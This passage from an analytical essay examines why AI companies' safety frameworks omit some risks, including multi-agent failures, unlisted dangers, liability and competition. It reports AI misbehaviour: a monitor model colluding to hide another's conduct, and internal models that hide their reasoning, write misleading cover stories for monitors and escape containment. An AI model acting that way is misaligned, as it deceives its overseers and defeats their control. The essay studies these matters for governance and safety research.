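A company could still help measure the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. AI companies have usage data that would help, and they could promise to publish summaries of it without setting any threshold.

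### Failures among many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that keep swerving to the same side. In conflict, their goals differ. Two negotiating agents might each serve their own company faithfully, yet make threats until they lose a deal that would have helped both companies. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, for example by keeping prices high in a market where they are meant to compete.

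Small errors can also compound. An agent that handles its task correctly 99% of the time might pass a test comfortably. But if 50 such agents work in a chain and their errors are independent, the whole chain is error-free only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

A group of agents may also have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. One agent could find a flaw in a network, another could write a harmless-looking piece of code, and a third could run it. Each agent might be below a company's threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by trying to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model, which could include teams of agents.

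Two agents can come into conflict even when each does what its developer and user intend, so such conflict is not an alignment risk in the narrow sense. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent therefore cannot prevent it. Collusion can be an alignment risk, most clearly when a model that is supposed to monitor another model helps it hide something. Company frameworks generally leave out multi-agent risks, but OpenAI's includes "colluding with oversight models" in its research category for undermining safeguards.

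Governments mention multi-agent risks even less often than they mention the concentration of power. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced Hammond and colleagues' work, notes that most research and policy discussions concern single agents or less advanced technology. Hammond and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to the fact that advanced multi-agent systems were still rare in early 2025, and partly to the fact that making even one agent safe remained an unsolved problem.

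It is also unclear who is responsible when agents from different companies clash, because neither company could have found the problem by testing only its own agent. But each company is still responsible for testing how copies of its own model behave together, including when one copy monitors another.

### Risks that nobody has identified

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that frameworks imply more confidence than companies have justified. A company lists the dangers it can foresee, tests for them and goes ahead if its model is below the thresholds. That is reasonable only if the risk from everything it failed to list or detect is small. None of the five companies whose frameworks the essay examined in 2025 gave an estimate of that risk.

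Perfect safeguards against every listed risk could still leave most of the danger. To take invented numbers, suppose a company reduces each of four listed risks to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.4%. If unlisted risks add another 2%, they make up about five-sixths of the total.

Collman and colleagues note that in its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that the threats it was not evaluating posed no substantial risk, but also left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. Poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is low. Collman and colleagues make a similar point about Meta, which would consider a risk only if it could identify a causal path. When a system is new and poorly understood, failing to find a path is only weak evidence that none exists.

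They also argue that unlisted dangers are likely to appear alongside listed ones. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a known threshold may also have crossed an unknown one. Safeguards aimed at the known ability might not cover the other.

All five companies have since replaced the frameworks that Collman and colleagues examined. OpenAI has accepted one of their criticisms and now treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do. Little has changed on unlisted risks. Google DeepMind says it continues to assess whether other kinds of severe risk may arise, but its rule that a model below every threshold is acceptable makes explicit the assumption they criticised. Anthropic said that its first risk report, in February 2026, covered "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

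One reply is that no plan can set a threshold for an ability nobody has thought of, because a threshold has to describe the ability. Anthropic says it cannot specify in much detail even which tests will show that a model has crossed its known thresholds. NASA, which Collman and colleagues cite as an example to follow, can base much of its estimate of a rocket's chance of failure on parts it has tested, but AI companies have no comparable record.

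Collman and colleagues answer that a company could still write "5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated". They think even a rough guess is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster and a 0.2% chance call for very different decisions. But a company that wants to proceed can choose a low number, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that third parties have difficulty trusting subjective probabilities they cannot reproduce. It proposes having language models act as a panel of experts. That might make an estimate easier to repeat, but the models could all overlook the same danger.

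The impossibility of listing every risk justifies leaving out thresholds and, to some extent, numbers, but not other precautions. A company can keep training runs off the internet, release models in stages and be ready to withdraw them, all without knowing what will go wrong. It can also pay people to look for new dangers, though SaferAI found that almost no company had promised to do this.

### Why governments might neglect the same risks

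The risk that a company's own leaders might use AI to seize power is probably the most damaging one for it to admit, because the company would have to tell customers, investors and governments that they may need protection from the people running it. If companies omit risks that are damaging to admit, this one should be among the least covered, and it is. But governments, which have no AI product to sell, also say little about it. The companies' neglect of this risk is therefore evidence of strategic ignorance only if something else explains the governments' silence.

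Legislators may have carried over these omissions from company frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Governments may also have their own motives for saying little about these risks. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states want to adopt AI quickly because they fear falling behind other countries and because AI could make their administration cheaper. It could also give rulers more control, since AI officials would not build independent power bases or refuse orders on principle. A government that wants these advantages has reason not to dwell on how leaders might abuse them or how citizens might lose influence. Heads of state are also among the people who could carry out an AI-enabled coup, so they would be writing rules against themselves.

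These motives are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that they shaped the documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a simpler explanation, that AI governance is new and some subjects have received little attention from anyone. The neglect of multi-agent risk supports this explanation. Admitting that agents might interact badly would embarrass a company or a government much less than admitting that its leaders might seize power. Yet both neglect multi-agent risk, and federal documents mention it less than half as often as the concentration of power. If avoiding embarrassment were the main motive, they should mention multi-agent risk more often than the concentration of power.

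Anthropic's mention of its chief executive is also evidence against a simple strategic explanation, because a company determined to avoid the subject would not have raised it. But Anthropic will not commit to those controls on its own, which fits a narrower version of the explanation, in which companies discuss a risk that is burdensome to address but avoid binding themselves. It treats its other industry-wide recommendations the same way, though, so it has not singled out the one about its leaders.

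Governments with no leading AI companies and little prospect of using AI to gain power would make a better comparison. If they neglected these risks too, motive would be a less likely explanation for the neglect. The archive behind the federal counts cannot provide this comparison because it is mostly American, and the United States has both leading companies and strong reasons to want powerful AI.

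## Which explanation fits the cases

At least seven explanations could account for the gaps in company frameworks. Several of them predict the same text. For example, a company that fears a lawsuit and a company that distrusts its own tests might both write that they "may" act. Distinguishing between the explanations requires facts that one predicts and another does not.

### What each explanation predicts

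Strategic ignorance is the most damaging of the seven explanations. A company that finds signs of misalignment in a model has to delay the model, tell a regulator, or explain later why it did neither, while a company that never ran the test can release the model in good conscience. Nobody has to order this, because managers only need to fund other tests first. If strategic ignorance explains the gaps, we would expect companies to seldom test for the risks that would cause them the most trouble if found, to seldom search for new ones, and to add rules on either only once outsiders can get the information anyway.

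If companies leave out risks because they fear liability, they must already know about those risks. A frank statement about a dangerous model could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. We would then expect to find the risks discussed in research papers or internal files, and public promises to be vaguest where someone can enforce them. We would also expect companies to be more open where the law penalizes omissions, as it does in filings for share sales.

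A more innocent explanation is that some risks cannot yet be measured well, and a threshold without a valid test can give false reassurance. If so, we would expect frameworks to be vague about every risk that is equally hard to measure, and to become firmer as tests improve. This explanation cannot account for omissions that involve no measurement, such as a missing internal audit.

A company might also keep its framework narrow on purpose, because engineers can act on three clear thresholds more easily than on thirty, and other policies can cover the remaining risks. If so, we would expect the company to publish a rule for choosing risks, apply it evenly, and protect against the excluded risks comparably well elsewhere.

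Executives who sincerely believe that a risk is low should say so openly, spend little on studying it, and say the same in private.

Companies may also overlook the same risks that governments do. If so, governments should leave out those risks even though they have no product to sell, and subjects that wouldn't embarrass a company should be missing about as often as those that would.

The last explanation is secrecy. A list of dangerous abilities can help an attacker, and an account of research methods can help a rival. If this is the concern, we should expect a company to withhold details from the public but show them to outsiders it trusts. Secrecy cannot explain a missing promise, though, because an attacker or a rival would learn nothing useful from "we will stop if our monitoring fails."

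### Testing the explanations against the cases

A fact helps us choose between two explanations only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of companies that fear lawsuits would write "may" in their frameworks, and so would 70% of companies that distrust their tests. A reader who starts with even odds and then sees "may" should put the chance of the lawsuit explanation at 53%, barely above the original 50%. Now suppose that 5% of companies that wanted to avoid learning about scheming would build sixteen tests for it, compared with 50% of companies that were only unsure how to measure it. Starting again from even odds, a reader who learns of the sixteen tests should put the chance of avoidance at about 9%.

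The table takes two facts from each of the six cases.

| Case | Fact | Fits | Counts against | Separates the explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It dropped its persuasion threshold after rating a model on it | Narrow purpose, low risk | Strategic ignorance, immature measurement | Yes |
| OpenAI | It listed manipulation in its legal document but not in its voluntary one | Narrow purpose, liability | Immature measurement, secrecy | Partly |
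| Google DeepMind | It set thresholds for deceptive alignment before the EU Code and built sixteen tests | Immature measurement | Strategic ignorance, low risk, blind spot | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | It called manipulation and misalignment exploratory but listed only manipulation as a risk domain | Narrow purpose, liability | Immature measurement | Partly |
| Anthropic | It published damaging facts about its models and training | None in particular | Strategic ignorance, liability | Yes |
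| Anthropic | It showed METR evidence that it withheld from the public | Secrecy, liability | Strategic ignorance | Partly |
| Other companies | xAI released a model that had failed its only test for loss of control | Low risk, immature measurement | Strategic ignorance, secrecy | Fits several |
| Other companies | Cohere excluded loss of control and gave its reasons | Immature measurement, narrow purpose, low risk | Liability, secrecy | Fits several |
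| Training and testing | The three leading companies had no separate rules for capability tests | Blind spot, low risk | Immature measurement | Partly |
| Training and testing | OpenAI and Anthropic described new safeguards in posts and not in frameworks | Liability, immature measurement | Strategic ignorance, secrecy | Fits several |
| Neglected risks | Companies and governments both neglect failures among AI agents, which are not embarrassing to admit | Blind spot, immature measurement | Strategic ignorance, liability | Yes |
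| Neglected risks | Almost no company promised to search for unlisted risks, although the EU Code requires it | Strategic ignorance, narrow purpose | Secrecy, blind spot | Partly |

Strategic ignorance fits the cases worst. Seven of the twelve facts count against it, mostly because the companies had run the tests, and only the lack of searches for new risks supports it. But the count exaggerates its weakness, because a company that avoids a subject leaves no tests or papers behind and so supplies few facts for the table. Half of the rows concern three companies that publish a great deal. Amazon or NVIDIA might look quite different if outsiders knew what they had chosen not to test.

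The explanation that companies sincerely believe the risks are low fits some companies better than others. It fits Cohere, which called the risks speculative. Anthropic rated the risk from its July models low, but its chief executive called for laws against the danger from later models, so the explanation fits only the July models. The two positions are consistent, but together they give Anthropic good reason to write exact rules for later models, and those rules remain vague.

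Immature measurement methods explain why no company states an acceptable chance of deception, but not why there is no rule about internet access during capability tests, because engineers can check that access without measuring the model. OpenAI's five published criteria support the explanation that its framework has a deliberately narrow purpose, but the policies that were supposed to cover persuasion instead contain no threshold that would stop a release.

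In these cases, the leading companies study alignment risks and publish unflattering results, but they seldom say which result would make them stop. None of the seven explanations fits this pattern exactly. Fear of liability comes closest, if it includes the companies' fear of being held to their own promises.

### Whether fines lead companies to promise less

SB 53 gives companies a concrete reason for that fear, because it fines them for breaking their own frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put their firmer promises in their voluntary policies, which the fines probably do not cover, rather than in their SB 53 frameworks. This is the best evidence that companies act on the fear, because each company's models and knowledge are the same in both documents.

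Overall, though, companies have not clearly promised less. Six companies have issued or rewritten frameworks since California enacted the law in September 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft now cover loss of control more fully than before. xAI removed its only numerical limit. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, but it did so in its voluntary policy and gave competition as the reason. European rules introduced in the same period pushed companies to cover more, so nobody can isolate the effect of the fines. OpenAI dropped persuasion five months before the law was enacted, so at least one company has reduced its coverage without the threat of those fines.

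The fine itself is too small to change much. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of breaking a promise and paying the maximum of $1 million faces an expected cost of $100,000. Delaying a leading model by a week would surely cost far more. Companies probably worry more about an official finding that they broke their word, which customers, investors and other courts could use against them.

Saying less in a safety framework may not protect a company from negligence claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not just by what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a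 company that left monitoring out of its framework could still be liable for failing to monitor. A voluntary standard could also help a court decide what was reasonable.

Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough documentation lowers a company's liability. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who heard from judges, lawyers and insurers that good records of governance help nuclear operators. The argument is persuasive for a company that acts on what it records. But a company that records a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, so its lawyers would still prefer that it not record the danger. Fear of liability should therefore be strongest at companies that release models despite known dangers, and a frank risk report is some evidence that a company is not one of them.

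Fines tied to a company's own text have another weakness. Employees at an AI company could perform every written duty and never look for anything else. Kierans and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Japan. According to Juraku and Sugawara, whom they cite, the way Japan governed nuclear power before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts despite formal compliance. If the state set a minimum standard, as California's November recommendations propose, companies would gain much less by writing a weak framework, though they could still treat the minimum as a checklist.

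### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies seldom explain in their published documents why they wrote them, so accounts from inside matter. On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

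OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were.

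Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation while this one was under way.

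Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny leaking information to a news site that had reported on how hard Astra was to monitor.

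Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a written rule while doing what their managers expected, and OpenAI might have enforced a rule it usually ignored. To judge them, an outsider would need the investigation's file, the policies in force at the time, and a record of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people who did not work on safety, none of which OpenAI has published.

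The firings are only indirectly relevant to the frameworks, since neither side says they were about what OpenAI put in one. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending or narrowing METR's work. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models from inside the company, which is good evidence against that fear.

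Their other fear, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, is harder to check, because frightened staff would say little about it. Such fear could also leave a company ignorant without anybody choosing it, because executives learn less when employees hesitate to raise problems or talk to outside testers. Staff had complained of similar pressure in 2024, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

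### Employees' fears and the missing documents

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

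OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei then confirmed part of the report. He wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and waited six weeks before starting to pre-train its next model.

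The *Axios* report is much weaker evidence than the dated projections and calculations that showed what Exxon and TEPCO knew. It names none of the employees who described these fears and reproduces no internal estimate or decision. A comparable record from an AI company might be a dated estimate of the chance that a model would escape control, and drafts showing that someone deleted the subject from the framework because of what it would cost. No such record has become public.

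The gap between the fears Mills reports and the companies' public statements is also smaller than the gap between Exxon's research and its advertising. OpenAI itself has said that Astra could sometimes evade monitors, and Anthropic has warned that it may become worse at measuring alignment. The employees differ from the companies mainly in distrusting their executives, and that distrust is a prediction about what the executives will choose to do. An executive overruling a documented safety objection would be evidence for that prediction, but the employees' accounts so far contain no such case.

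METR's review of Anthropic's internal data is the closest outsiders have come to a company's files. METR found an understatement there, but it could be an honest mistake, and Anthropic had supplied the data that revealed it.

### Young science as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety practices, including frameworks, can also help companies head off regulation, a purpose that has little to do with hiding facts. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge add that a company can use technology to influence laws that do not exist yet.

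Their example from safety frameworks is the if-then commitment, a promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. Companies present the tests behind these promises as rigorous enough to rely on but too immature to base laws on. In 2023, OpenAI urged governments to help develop "nascent" methods for evaluating risk. In 2024, Amodei, writing about a California bill, called the nascency of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research makes the tests look more scientific, which makes voluntary promises look more adequate, so legislators can keep waiting.

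Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety practices are ineffective, and they accept that a practice can protect people as well as serve a company. That makes their argument fair, but they show only an effect that frameworks can have, not why anyone wrote one. The two claims about the science are also compatible, because a test can be good enough for a company to act on this year and still too unsettled to put into a statute that takes years to amend.

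Later events partly support Yew and Judge. Frameworks did not prevent three states from passing laws, but those laws let companies decide most of the content, which is close to the self-governance that Yew and Judge describe.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson applies the study of ignorance to AI under the term "algorithmic agnotology." This approach encourages people to ask who benefits when the public does not know how a system behaves. It is not enough to show which explanation is right, because the study of ignorance covers innocent gaps in knowledge as well as deliberate deception, and a single safety framework could contain both.

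Yew and Judge also cite work by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. The comparison fits the demand that lawmakers wait for more evidence. It fits the companies' statements about danger much less well, because tobacco executives told the public that their product might be harmless, while AI executives say that theirs might be catastrophic.

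### Executives and staff who warn of catastrophe

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI could soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories, about a third, worked at OpenAI.

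On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) named loss of control among AI's serious risks and called for slower progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

On November 30, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside companies. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI that is far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

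These statements are strong evidence against the theory that the leading companies simply hide the danger. They also make it hard to believe that these executives privately think the risk is negligible. But the statements are mostly calls for somebody else to act. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, and it commits its signatories to nothing. OpenAI's statement supporting the letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

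The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. By early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Executives cannot pass laws, so this is better evidence about Washington than about whether the executives were sincere.

### Regulatory capture and marketing

Critics offer two commercial reasons for the warnings. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. The arithmetic is sound, since a $20 million compliance programme would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion a year, but 40% for one earning $50 million.

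The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and paperwork weigh more on small companies. But a required wait before a new model can be used to build its successor would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, as would a government power to block training. Even these rules could help the leading company, because it would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Capture also does not require insincerity, since a company can believe in a rule and profit from it. The size of the advantage depends on details such as which models a law exempts.

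Some critics charge that the warnings are marketing, since a warning about a product's power also advertises the product. Quartz wrote that a cautionary essay by Amodei from January 2026 "also reads as a positioning statement". Karpf notes that by September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If marketing were the main purpose, the warnings should focus on how capable the models are, avoid the company's own failures, and win the company support.

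Anthropic's record does not match that prediction well. The company has published its training mistakes and its models' break-ins, which make it look careless as well as powerful. The warnings have also done political damage. By October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Marketing explains the hopeful parts of the essays better. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Investors would welcome that more than a warning about loss of control.

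Karpf's more important question is whether the industry should police itself at all. That question deserves an answer whatever Amodei's motives are, because a sincere executive can still be a poor judge of the company's own models. Amodei partly accepts the point in his November proposals, which would give the final decision to the government.

### Cheap warnings and costly promises

A general warning does little harm to the company that issues it because it applies to every developer. A customer who hears that AI may escape human control gains nothing by switching developers. But if a company says that its own model evades its monitors, customers have a reason to leave, regulators have a reason to investigate, and plaintiffs can quote the statement. Companies that considered only these consequences would issue many general warnings and almost no specific admissions.

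The leading companies make more specific admissions than that, including OpenAI's about Astra, but they rarely make specific promises. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to stop. It still delayed its next model, which suggests that it objects more to being required to slow down than to slowing down itself.

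Competition could explain this combination without any wish to hide the risk. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. A law that slowed both would give each 3. Executives in this position would sincerely ask for a law and refuse to commit to slowing down without one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry in these terms in July, and Anthropic's current policy makes some of its commitments conditional on what competitors do.

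Companies can also use competition as an excuse. Those that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to hold back unsafe models, even though they had competitors then too. OpenAI slowed Astra on its own, and Anthropic waited six weeks without needing a rival to agree. A company can evidently manage a short pause, so it could promise one in defined circumstances without promising to stop for years.

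Competition also doesn't explain omissions that a company could fix with barely any delay. Amazon would not fall behind by adding a sentence on why its framework leaves out loss of control. The seven companies that scored zero on internal audit could appoint an auditor without delaying a model, and almost any company could pay a few people to look for dangers that are not on its list. Strategic ignorance remains a serious possibility for these omissions, alongside habit and inattention. Minutes or emails showing that someone proposed such a step, and why managers rejected it, would help distinguish these explanations.
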